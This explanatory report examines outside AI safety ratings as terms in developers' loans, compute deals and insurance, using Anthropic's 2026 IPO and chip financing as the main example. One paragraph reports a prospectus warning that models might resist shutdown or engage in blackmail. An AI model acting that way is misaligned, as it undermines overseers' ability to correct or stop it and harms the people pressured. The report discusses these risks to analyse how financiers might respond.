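# Third-party safety ratings as conditions for AI developers' financing and compute access

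## What a safety rating is and how AI developers obtain money and computing power

A safety rating is an outside body's opinion, summarised as a grade, of how well an AI developer controls the risks its systems pose to others. The idea is modelled on credit ratings, which agencies such as Moody's and S&P give to borrowers and which lenders write into their contracts. The companies to be rated are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Some of them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent most of their compute (the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run models) and pay for it partly with money from investors and lenders. A bank, an insurer or a cloud provider could ask such a company for a good safety grade before dealing with it, or charge it more for a poor one. So far, safety grades for AI developers exist mainly as public scorecards.

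The grade falls on a scale, such as A to F, so a lender can choose the minimum it will accept. It is an opinion because the rater judges from incomplete evidence and guarantees nothing. The rater must also be outside the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes tests by developers and their hired contractors from third-party evaluation, which benefits from a lack of commercial and contractual ties to the developer. A rater paid by the company it rates is a third party only in a weaker sense.

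A safety rater would have to choose which risks to count. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on developers, covers four kinds: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended system behavior; failures of information security, such as the theft of a model; and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. It leaves out slower changes, such as the gradual loss of skills across a society, because it is limited to risks that link directly to something a company did or failed to do.

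### Five outside opinions on one company

Four other kinds of outside opinion are easy to confuse with a safety rating.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, testers might ask a model several hundred questions about nerve agents and count the useful answers.

An audit is an outside check of a company's claims and practices against criteria, using evidence the public cannot see, such as training records, board minutes, and interviews with staff. According to Brundage and colleagues, auditors verify particular claims, such as how much compute a training run used, and compare the company's systems and practices with a standard.

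A certification is a pass-or-fail statement that a company or product meets a stated standard. It often follows an audit (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025, *AI Governance through Markets*).

A credit rating is a graded opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Grades of BBB- or better (Baa3 on Moody's scale) are investment grade, and many insurers and pension funds may buy only bonds with these grades. AI developers have begun to receive credit ratings. Kroll Bond Rating Agency gave Anthropic BB+, one notch below investment grade, in June 2026, according to Hindustan Times (2026). By September, bankers were reportedly pressing both OpenAI and Anthropic to win investment-grade ratings quickly (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs*).

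All five opinions can differ about the same company on the same day. Take an invented developer, Larkfield:

| Opinion | What the outside body examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The public model's answers to 400 requests for help with weapons | It refused all 400 |
| Audit | Larkfield's claim that it monitors all internal use of its models | False: its logs cover about 60% of use |
| Certification | Office and data-centre security, against a published standard | Pass |
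| Credit rating | Cash, customer contracts, debts | A- |
| Safety rating | Test results, audit findings, security, and who can overrule the safety staff | D |

None of the assessors made a mistake. The testers examined the model that customers can buy, while Larkfield's engineers use a stronger internal version with fewer safeguards. The security standard has no clause on monitoring internal use, so the gap in the logs does not affect the certificate. The credit analysts saw long contracts with solvent customers. The safety rater gave a D because the unmonitored 40% includes the strongest models, and because the chief executive can release a model over the safety team's objections. Another rater could weigh the same facts differently and give a C, since combining them into one grade requires judgement.

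Larkfield is a sound borrower but an unsafe developer. It is just as possible for a company to guard its models well and test them for months before release, yet have only four months of cash left. Creditors lose money when the borrower cannot pay, and harm that its systems do to strangers contributes to that risk only if the company faces damages or fines or loses customers as a result.

A formula in Moreira Tomei and colleagues makes the gap visible. It gives the value of an investment after an allowance for risk:

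RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

Here E(X) is the expected financial return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of possible returns, and λ is the investor's dislike of that uncertainty. E(X) is a private return, and the authors note that it leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone explicitly puts it in. Suppose Larkfield's next model has an expected return of 100, a standard deviation of 20, and investors with a λ of 0.5. Its risk-adjusted value is 90. Now add a 1% chance that the model does 5,000 worth of damage to strangers. The expected harm is 50, half the expected return, yet if the strangers bear all of it the value to investors is still 90. If a court could make Larkfield pay in full, E(X) would drop to 50, the standard deviation would jump to about 498, and the value would fall to roughly minus 199. (The numbers are invented, and a credit analyst would look at the chance of default and not at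 RAV, but the omission is the same.)

### A model, a company's practices, or expected harm

Two raters can also disagree because they are grading different things.

A rater may grade a model, which is the easiest and narrowest thing to test. Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" to mean judging one component in isolation and treating the verdict as if it covered the whole organisation. In their view, risk comes from how software, hardware and governance interact, and a model can do harm without reaching a customer. Models also change, so a finding that was accurate on the day of the assessment may mislead within days or weeks.

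A rater may instead grade a company's practices, such as how it decides on releases, who guards the models, and what happens after an incident. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, scores the safety policies that companies publish, though a published policy is evidence only of what a company has promised.

A rater may instead grade a company's expected harm by multiplying the probability of each kind of accident by the damage it would do and adding up the results. This can reverse a ranking based on safety practices. Suppose careful Company A has a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would cost others $50 billion, while careless Company B has a 2% chance of one that would cost $1 billion. A's expected harm is $500 million a year, compared with $20 million for B, because A's systems are more powerful or more people rely on them.

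A safety rating, as defined above, is an opinion on how well a developer *controls* its risks. It is closest to a grade of the developer's practices, with tests of its models as part of the evidence. But an insurer that will pay for the damage needs an estimate of the expected harm, and a hospital choosing between two models may care most about how safe the models themselves are. The depth of the rater's review also matters, because a confident D calls for a different response than a tentative one. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for depth, with four AI Assurance Levels.

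### The channels of capital and compute

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its prospectus shows how much a frontier developer can depend on others. The amended version of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, a cumulative $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest from 2031 to 2045. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost $17 billion.

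Anthropic may not have to spend the full total. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), which covered an amendment from a week earlier, reported that $213.8 billion of the commitments were subject to termination rights or to prior conditions such as financing and regulatory approval.

Money and compute reach the company through several channels.

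A company does not have to repay money it raises by selling shares. Anthropic's public offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to Hindustan Times. Mint's *Anthropic IPO* reports that seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip designer Broadcom, agreed to invest another $26 billion alongside the offering.

Banks lend through revolving credit facilities, which let the borrower draw, repay and draw again up to a limit. Anthropic has a five-year facility of up to $15 billion, with a borrowing cost that varies with the company's credit rating, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026).

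Bonds are loans split into tradable pieces, which a company sells to many investors. The American market for investment-grade corporate bonds is about $8.6 trillion, compared with $1.7 trillion for lower-rated "junk" bonds, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*.

Convertible notes are debt that can turn into shares instead of being repaid in cash. Anthropic owed Amazon $6.2 billion in such notes at the end of June 2026, and The Business Times reported that Anthropic had the option to borrow another $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google.

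A developer can also lease chips from a company set up only for the deal, which borrows the money to buy them and repays the debt from the rent. Two such deals for Anthropic came to $35 billion and $63 billion. In the larger one, Broadcom, which sells the chips, promised to cover any fall in their value up to the full amount of the senior debt, the loans with first claim on the assets. The senior lenders are therefore relying on Broadcom at least as much as on Anthropic. Mint reported that Google would similarly pay the remaining rent on a data-centre lease in Kentucky, or a termination fee, if Anthropic became insolvent.

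AI developers get most of their compute through long contracts with cloud providers, which own data centres and rent out capacity. Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion up to July 2033 and Amazon $110 billion up to April 2036. It owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can cancel only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract. A contract with SpaceX's AI unit, however, can be terminated on 90 days' notice from March, according to Infobae.

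Anthropic uses its compute largely to make new models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated that training, research and internal use accounted for at least 66% of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, and service to customers for at most 27%. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool, so in a shortage it would have to choose between serving paying customers and developing its next model.

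Distribution partnerships, the last channel, bring in revenue. Cloud providers sell Claude to their own customers and keep a share of the sales. Such a partnership is often part of a larger deal. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft pledged to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Microsoft's customers gained access to more versions of Claude, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*. The prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are investors, customers, cloud providers, distributors and competitors at the same time, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

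### The argument in five premises

Sources differ on how far this dependence could make developers safer. Moreira Tomei and colleagues argue that insurance, audits, purchasing standards and investors' own inquiries can steer developers, but that market forces alone may not protect the public. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) goes much further, arguing that once insurers can turn away systems without a certificate, an uncertified system is "uninsurable, and therefore commercially unusable".

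For safety ratings, the argument needs five premises, and it fails if any one of them does.

1. Frontier developers need outside capital and compute. They cannot build their next models from their own earnings and on their own chips.
2. Those who supply capital and compute have reason to care about safety, because a serious accident at the developer would cost them money, customers or reputation.
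3. From a rating, suppliers learn something that they could not cheaply find out for themselves. Few banks can test a model for dangerous abilities, and no developer wants to open its records to every lender.
4. The rating tracks actual safety. Developers with better grades really do control their risks better, and do not merely document them better.
5. A developer that meets a refusal or a higher price changes its conduct, not its supplier.

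If all five are true, suppliers who withhold or reprice capital and compute according to a safety rating will make developers safer.

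## How a rating becomes a term in a financing contract

Lenders already reprice loans and withhold funds according to credit ratings, and the same clauses could be tied to a safety rating. The rating's effect would depend on the clause, since some only require the borrower to report its rating while others cut off funding.

### Six kinds of term, from weak to strong

The mildest term is a duty to disclose. Larkfield, the invented developer with an A- for credit and a D for safety, might have to tell its bank about any change in its safety grade within five days. The bank would learn of the change but gain no right to act on it. Share offerings work in much the same way. Investors bought Anthropic's shares even though 94 of the 335 pages in its October filing describe risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI models (Muppidi and Hirsch, *7 figures to figure out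 Anthropic’s business*).

A pricing grid is a table in a loan contract that lists a margin for each rating. The margin is the interest a bank charges on top of a market benchmark. When an agency changes the borrower's rating, the margin changes to the one listed for the new rating, without any negotiation or default. If the margin rises, the borrower can pay the extra interest and carry on as before.

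A loan covenant can require an AI developer to maintain a minimum safety rating. Suppose Larkfield promises its banks to keep a grade of C or better, then falls to D. The contract would probably give it some weeks to regain the grade. If it failed, the banks could refuse new loans and demand immediate repayment of the old ones, or they could do nothing. In practice, a covenant mostly gives banks the right to renegotiate. They often waive a breach in return for a fee, a higher margin or more collateral, because a bankrupt borrower may cost them more than the breach did.

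With a collateral release, the lenders' claim on particular assets, such as servers or bank accounts, ends when the borrower's rating reaches an agreed level. Any guarantees of the debt by other companies in the borrower's group end at the same time. To a growing company this can be worth more than a small cut in interest, since it can pledge the freed assets for another loan.

Lenders can also hold money back until the borrower meets a condition. This is usually stronger than a covenant because the bank can keep the money if Larkfield doesn't meet the condition. After a breach of covenant, the bank must try to recover money that Larkfield may already have spent.

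Many AI financing deals already pay out only when certain conditions are met. Amazon's credit facility for Anthropic becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Google and the chipmaker AMD tie part of their funding to Anthropic's lease obligations or to their equipment entering service, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). Some of the debt for Anthropic's chips pays out in instalments, and a lender could attach a new safety condition to each one. But investors tend to dislike lending in stages because the slow payout can reduce their return. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal* reports that some turned that deal down for this reason.

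The strongest term lies outside the borrower's contract, in rules that bar many insurers and pension funds from buying bonds rated below investment grade, whatever interest they pay. Larkfield cannot negotiate these rules away because they bind the buyers. It can only look for other buyers, and there are fewer of them. A $50 billion bond programme would equal about 0.6% of the American market for investment-grade corporate bonds, but about 3% of the junk-bond market.

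SpaceX shows how fast the gate can open. It went public in 2026, quickly won investment-grade ratings from all three big agencies, and sold $25 billion of bonds in June, according to The Business Times. (The bonds fell in price at once, so the rating got SpaceX into the market without making its lenders happy.)

### Anthropic's credit terms in 2026

Anthropic's revolving credit facility ties the interest rate and collateral requirements to the company's credit ratings. Banks led by Morgan Stanley agreed in September 2026 to lend up to $15 billion. Anthropic would pay 0.75 percentage point over the benchmark with an A rating and 1.25 points with a BBB-, The Business Times reports. The lenders would give up their guarantees and security once at least two of Moody's, S&P and Fitch rated Anthropic investment grade.

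Release of the collateral depends on which agencies give the rating as well as on the grade. Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), which gave Anthropic its BB+, is not one of the three, so an upgrade from KBRA would not release the collateral. Because two of the three must agree, a single lenient or harsh agency cannot decide the outcome. A safety clause would likewise have to specify exactly whose grades count, and provide for a rater that closes or stops publishing.

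By late November none of the three rating agencies had published a rating for Anthropic, though bankers had lobbied them for investment grade. Bond-fund managers expected a double-B, one or two notches below that, according to Hindustan Times. CoinGape's *Blackstone Warns Anthropic Could Receive High Junk Credit Rating Following IPO* reports that Blackstone, an investment firm that finances Anthropic's chips, had told its investors to expect the same.

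KBRA based its rating on thin evidence. Anthropic gave the agency its revenue, adjusted operating income and a second-quarter forecast, but not its free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) or its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization). KBRA estimated both and used a risk score in place of a full financial model, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026). It also lacked the detailed terms of up to $42 billion in convertible notes that Anthropic may issue to Broadcom, according to 许's *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (2026).

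These are large gaps, since a company pays interest out of cash flow and the notes could add far more debt than KBRA was rating. One of KBRA's inputs was cautious. Anthropic had forecast second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, and the actual figure was $11.56 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: 9 things investors must examine* (2026). Revenue alone is little guide to the missing cash-flow figures. The rating was still enough for investors, who bought the debt it covered, the junior part of a $35 billion chip deal.

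The price of the chip debt depends heavily on who stands behind it:

| Debt | Amount | Cost to the borrower | Broadcom's backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026, senior notes for banks | about $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasuries | Yes |
| June 2026, senior notes for other investors | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| June 2026, junior debt | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |
| October 2026, junior debt | $18 billion | more than 10% | No |

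The June figures come from The Paypers and the October figures from CoinGape. In June, investors who relied on Anthropic's credit wanted 2.75 percentage points more than those who could also turn to Broadcom, or about $124 million a year on $4.5 billion. Part of that gap compensates junior lenders for being repaid after senior ones if the deal fails, so the part that reflects Anthropic's credit alone is smaller.

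Between June and October, the cost of junior debt rose by at least one and a half points, but KBRA rated it BB+ both times. Another agency, Morningstar DBRS, rated the October debt one notch lower, at BB. The October deal was four times as large, which may explain much of the increase. Still, a pricing grid tied to KBRA's rating would not have raised the rate.

In the October deal, if Anthropic stops paying its rent and the chips sell for less than 72.5% of what is still outstanding, Broadcom must make up the shortfall, UA.News reports. If $50 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $25 billion, Broadcom would pay $11.25 billion. A safety clause would therefore do less good if only the senior lenders could enforce it, because they lose least if Anthropic fails.

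The reported terms of Anthropic's revolver, chip debt and convertible notes depend on credit ratings, revenue and the delivery of equipment, not on an outside safety rating. No public financing contract is known to require an outside AI safety rating, but loan contracts are often private, so such a clause may exist.

### A safety grade in the same grid

Suppose Anthropic's banks added a safety adjustment of 5 basis points, as a discount for a good grade and a surcharge for a poor one. The two ends of the grid might then look like this, in percentage points over the benchmark:

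| Credit rating | Safety grade A or B | Safety grade C | Safety grade D or F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| BBB- | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.30 |

A reckless developer with strong finances would still borrow far more cheaply than a careful one with weak finances.

The sums are also small. If Anthropic drew the whole $15 billion, 5 basis points would cost it $7.5 million a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day, so the surcharge would equal about an hour's revenue. The full half-point difference between an A and a BBB- would cost $75 million a year, or about ten hours' revenue.

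Even these figures are too high for a company that has not borrowed the money, because a higher margin on an unused credit line costs almost nothing. Anthropic had $14.8 billion of the facility available at the end of September, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B as Stock Plunge Leaves Investors Facing Brutally Dismal* (2026), so it had used almost none of it.

Earning a better grade could cost Anthropic more than the surcharge of $7.5 million a year. If the extra testing delayed a new model by a week, and the delay cost 1% of that week's revenue, the company would lose $12.9 million. Anthropic seems unlikely to give up a week's lead over OpenAI to avoid the surcharge, though its finance department will notice the $7.5 million and may well ask the safety team about it.

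A price step can hurt a borrower if it is big enough. To take 1% of Anthropic's revenue, at the third quarter's pace, the margin on a fully drawn facility would have to rise by about 4.5 points. Anthropic has already accepted a step of nearly that size from a supplier, though it would seem extreme in a bank loan. Its notes to Broadcom carry 9% interest, which rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News. On the full $42 billion, the extra 4 points would cost $1.68 billion a year, or nine days' revenue. Broadcom could then also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. Broadcom got these terms because its own money was at risk, and a lender would need to care nearly as much about safety to ask for a similar penalty.

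The effect of a gate depends on how easily the developer can replace the loan or do without it. If Anthropic lost the $15 billion facility and could borrow the same sum elsewhere at 3 percentage points more, the gate would cost it $450 million a year, sixty times the grid's surcharge of 5 basis points. If nobody else would lend, it would have to cut its plans by $15 billion. If it did not need the money, the gate would cost it almost nothing. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, about ten times the size of the facility, so a gate on this contract alone would have had little effect that autumn. A gate would have more effect on a developer that was short of cash, or if many lenders refused the same grade at once.

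### Ship mortgages and sustainability-linked loans

In shipping, a classification society, such as Lloyd's Register or Bureau Veritas, sets technical rules for hulls and machinery. Its surveyors check each ship every year, and more thoroughly every five years. A ship that meets the rules is "in class". A typical ship mortgage requires the owner to keep the ship in class with a society that the bank accepts, and to make the repairs that the surveyors order. If the ship loses its class, the bank can call in the loan. Insurers and many of the states that register ships also require class, so the owner can't avoid the requirement by changing banks.

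Certificates from ship classification societies have a mixed record. The tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 with a valid certificate from the Italian society RINA, to which its owner had moved it the year before. The *Prestige*, with a certificate from the American Bureau of Shipping, broke up off Spain in November 2002. Both oil spills ruined long stretches of coast. In 2012, France's highest court held RINA liable for its part in the *Erika* disaster. Oil companies have shared their own tanker inspection reports since 1993, because a class certificate alone did not give them enough information about the ships they hired.

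Ships have become much safer. The world lost more than 200 large vessels a year in the early 1990s and only a few dozen a year recently, by the insurer Allianz's count. Classification probably helped, but governments also stepped up inspections in port and required double hulls on tankers, and navigation improved, so nobody can say how much the mortgage clause contributed. The clause does exclude ships that no reputable classification society will accept, but it does not reliably catch a bad ship that a surveyor has passed.

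Sustainability-linked loans are the closer match for the safety grid above. In 2017 the Dutch company Philips agreed a €1 billion revolving facility with 16 banks. The interest rate would fall if Philips's score from Sustainalytics, a firm that rates companies on environmental and social matters, improved, and rise if the score worsened. This put an outside opinion about conduct rather than credit into an ordinary pricing grid. The market for these loans then grew to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, though many of them use targets set by the borrower and its banks together, such as a cut in emissions. The rate adjustment is often 5 basis points or less, and 5 basis points on €1 billion is €500,000 a year.

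Studies give little sign that sustainability-linked loans changed what borrowers did. *Who Benefits from Sustainability-Linked Loans?* (Du, Harford and Shin, 2023) found no significant improvement in borrowers' environmental and social performance after they took out the loans. *ESG Lending* (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) found that scores worsened after the loan among borrowers that disclosed little about its terms. In June 2023, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority wrote to banks with concerns about weak incentives and conflicts of interest in the market.

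This evidence doesn't test the idea cleanly. Companies that already score well are more likely to want such a loan and have less room to improve, the scores are noisy, and a borrower that helps choose its own target can pick an easy one. Still, the result is what one would expect from a penalty of this size. A larger penalty, tied to a grade the borrower could not influence, might do better.

### When a downgrade cuts off the money

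Strong terms are dangerous because they can all take effect on the same day. Enron, an American energy trader, told investors on 19 November 2001 that a fall below investment grade could force it to repay or secure about $3.9 billion of debt. The three big agencies cut its rating below that level on 28 November, and a rival that had agreed to buy it withdrew. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. Fraudulent accounts had ruined the company long before, but the rating triggers left it almost no time to arrange a less damaging outcome.

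The insurer AIG had a rating trigger in its contracts protecting banks against losses on mortgage securities. If AIG's credit rating fell, it had to hand over more collateral. All three major rating agencies downgraded it on 15 September 2008. AIG estimated that it needed more than $20 billion to meet the resulting demands, and on 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

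Ordinary downgrades do less damage. *Debt Structure and Credit Ratings* (Bedendo and Siming, 2016) examines rating changes at listed American non-financial companies from 2001 to 2013. In the three days around a downgrade, share prices fell by more than market movements could explain, and the drop was largest for junk-rated companies. Over the next two years, downgraded companies reduced their debt relative to their market value.

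Junk-rated companies with more bank debt lost less of their share value. By the paper's estimates, a company with half its debt from banks would lose about 0.8 percentage points less than one with a tenth. This may be because banks know more about a borrower than scattered bondholders do and can renegotiate more easily. The companies that banks choose to lend to may also be sounder in ways not captured in the data.

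Bedendo and Siming also cite earlier findings that bear on sudden triggers. Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad (2011) documented that regulation pushed holders into large forced sales of bonds after downgrades to junk. Tang (2009) and Almeida and colleagues (2015) found that even mechanical downgrades, which reflected no change in the companies themselves, caused companies to cut borrowing and investment.

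Gustavo Manso's *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (2013) explains how a rating can cause the outcome it predicts. In his model, a borrower's interest cost rises when its rating falls, so the agency's prediction of default changes the chance of default. For example, a company might have $1 billion of debt and $70 million a year to pay the interest. With a good rating it pays 5%, or $50 million, and survives, but with a bad rating it pays 9%, or $90 million, and defaults. Either rating would prove accurate, so an agency that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the one that lets the company survive. Manso also shows that a small shock can push a borrower from the good outcome to the bad one, causing a downgrade of several notches or an immediate default.

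A safety downgrade could set off a similar spiral. Suppose thieves copy Larkfield's strongest model. Larkfield has $600 million in cash and owes $300 million a month for compute under contracts it cannot cancel. An investigation and new security hardware would cost $200 million. The rater, which had just raised Larkfield to a C, cuts it back to a D, so the lenders withhold the next $1 billion instalment. Larkfield's cash will now last about 40 days if it pays for the investigation and hardware, or two months if it doesn't. The managers who most want to save the company therefore have a reason to put the work off, and everyone on the staff has learned that reporting a theft can lose the company its funding. The rater may also hesitate to give another D after seeing lenders withhold money over this one.

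The analogy with credit is imperfect because a lender gains nothing when an energy trader collapses, while the public may well gain when a dangerous developer can no longer afford to train a stronger model. A good safety clause would therefore cut off money for new training but leave money for security, repairs and serving existing customers.

Marine insurers have long used a similar term. Under the standard British hull clauses of 1983, cover ends automatically when a ship loses its class, but if the ship is at sea, cover continues until the next port. If damage that the policy covers caused the loss of class, cover ends only if the ship then leaves port without the classification society's approval. This gives the owner time for repairs without letting the ship keep trading as usual under the policy.

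A lender could write the same idea into a loan to Larkfield by paying the security contractors directly and withholding the rest of the instalment until the grade recovered. But the $200 million the lender spent on repairs would free the same amount of Larkfield's own cash for training. To prevent that, the contract would also have to limit how much compute Larkfield used for new models, and someone would have to check that Larkfield complied. Checking is difficult at a company like Anthropic, which runs its compute as one shared pool.

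## Why lenders, shareholders and insurers might or might not ask for a safety rating

Only a financier with a lot to lose from an accident has reason to demand a penalty large enough to hurt a developer. Few financiers have that much to lose, because contracts and company law cap their losses no matter how much harm an accident does to other people.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, has a 0.1% chance each year of an accident that does $100 billion of harm. Society's expected loss is $100 million a year. A lender to whom Larkfield owes $1 billion can lose only that billion, so its expected loss is at most $1 million a year. If Larkfield's shares are worth $50 billion and its liability insurance pays up to $50 million, the full picture looks like this:

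| Who bears the loss | Most they can lose | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $100 billion | $100 million |
| Shareholders | $50 billion | $50 million |
| Lender | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Insurer | $50 million | $50,000 |

The last three rows are ceilings. If no court held Larkfield liable and its customers stayed, all three could be close to zero.

Suppose Larkfield could halve the risk by spending $40 million a year on better security. Society would save $50 million a year, so the spending is worthwhile. Shareholders would save at most $25 million and pay the whole $40 million, so they would prefer not to spend it. The lender would welcome the extra security, since Larkfield pays for it, but would gain at most $500,000 a year, so it has no reason to spend more than that on finding out how secure Larkfield is.

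The gap widens as the accident gets worse. If the harm were $10 trillion, society's expected loss would be $10 billion a year and the other three rows would not change. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi remarks that a company's stock and bonds perform identically if its AI kills everyone.

For a company as valuable as Anthropic, limited liability matters less than the table suggests. Its shares were worth about $1.18 trillion in late November 2026, according to Hindustan Times, so its owners could in principle pay for $100 billion of damage and still have most of their money. Whether they would have to pay depends on the courts, which have decided few cases about harm from AI.

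### Lenders

A lender earns the same interest whether Larkfield's shares double or stand still, so it prefers caution to growth as long as the caution doesn't endanger repayment. This makes lenders natural but weak allies of a safety team.

A lender's expected losses justify only a small penalty for a poor grade. If a D grade meant a 0.3% yearly chance of an accident that wiped out the whole loan, and a B meant 0.1%, the fair difference in interest would be 0.2 percentage points. The 4.5-point penalty that would cost Anthropic about 1% of its revenue would be justified only if a poor grade added 4.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of losing the whole loan.

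Smaller incidents probably matter more to a bank, because they are more likely and can still interrupt the borrower's income. Customers may leave after a break-in, or a government may restrict a model. In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS.

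A safety rating of the borrower alone would miss some of this risk. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and regulation that hurt its own business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A bank lending to Anthropic therefore has some reason to care how OpenAI guards its models.

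Bond investors' stated worries are financial. Craig Manchuck, a bond-fund manager at Osterweis Capital Management, asked how anyone could price the debt of a company that had committed to spend $900 billion, Hindustan Times reports. Analysts also worried that chipmakers were guaranteeing loans to the cloud providers that rent chips to AI developers.

A lender would probably buy a safety assessment as one part of a credit report. The lender would want to know how likely it is that an incident during the term of the loan would leave the borrower unable to repay. A dangerous developer with plenty of cash and good lawyers could score well on such an assessment.

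### Shareholders

Shareholders have more to lose than lenders, but they also collect the gains from taking a risk. Suppose releasing a model six months early would add $5 billion to the value of Larkfield's shares but carry a 1% chance of an accident that destroyed the company and did $1 trillion of harm. Shareholders would take on an expected loss of $500 million to gain $5 billion, while society's expected loss would be $10 billion.

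Large pension and index funds are a partial exception, because they own shares in nearly every listed company. A fund that owned 1% of everything would lose $500 million on its Larkfield shares if Larkfield collapsed. If $600 billion of the trillion fell on other listed companies, the fund would lose another $6 billion on those. A 1% chance of losing $6.5 billion is an expected loss of $65 million, more than the $50 million the fund would gain from the early release. Such a fund should want Larkfield to wait, and it might pay for ratings to learn which developers were taking such gambles.

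A public shareholder in Anthropic could do little with a safety rating except sell its shares. Public investors hold Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The founders control a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A separate trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. Even if every public shareholder voted for an outside safety rating, the founders could outvote them.

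Anthropic's founders and trustees might want a rating themselves. The company says that avoiding AI's dangers is part of its purpose, and nothing in its share structure stops it from inviting an outside rater. But the people who already run the company would be choosing this without any financier requiring it.

Investors already buy scorecards of AI developers. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, gave Anthropic 8.0 for "governance optionality" before the company published its prospectus. The score depended partly on whether the founders would keep control and whether the trust would keep its powers. Both affect safety because they determine who can overrule whom, but investors also care about them for financial reasons.

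Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that models might "resist shutdown" or engage in "blackmail", and that new ones might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. However, companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and investors can't tell from such a list whether Anthropic is more or less likely than OpenAI to let these things happen.

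Shareholders would have most reason to buy a rating that ranks developers by the chance that a safety problem delays a product, drives away customers or brings in a regulator. Such a rating would give little weight to harm that the company never has to pay for.

### Insurers

Insurers seem most likely to be the first customers for a safety rating, because their business is pricing the risk of accidents. They also usually renew policies every year, so they can act on a new grade much sooner than a bank that has made a five-year loan.

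So far many have chosen to stay out. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, CSIS reports. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed wording that would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. (AIG obtained permission for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it.)

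An insurer that excludes AI risks from its policies has no use for a safety rating. But its customers still face those risks, and some of them look for specialist cover. Specialist insurers need a way to tell safer customers from riskier ones, so exclusions could create demand for ratings.

The specialist AI insurance market is small. According to CSIS, Armilla offers each customer up to $25 million of cover, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, offers up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million in 2025, one-fifth of the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. OpenAI also considered setting aside investors' money for lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

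A developer that insures itself has no outside insurer that might ask for a safety rating. Both companies have reportedly explored captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive can help the parent manage its money and perhaps lower its taxes, but it seems very unlikely to refuse coverage over a poor safety rating.

Insurers say they don't have enough information to set a price. A customer knows which models it runs and how carefully it supervises them, but the insurer mostly has to take its word. Careless companies may therefore be the most eager to buy insurance, and customers may become less careful once they are insured. Tighter restrictions on access to the strongest models make this worse. CSIS cites an analysis by the broker Gallagher Re, which concluded that insurers who cannot examine such models must "price uncertainty rather than risk". A rater with access to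 the developer's records could provide some of the missing information.

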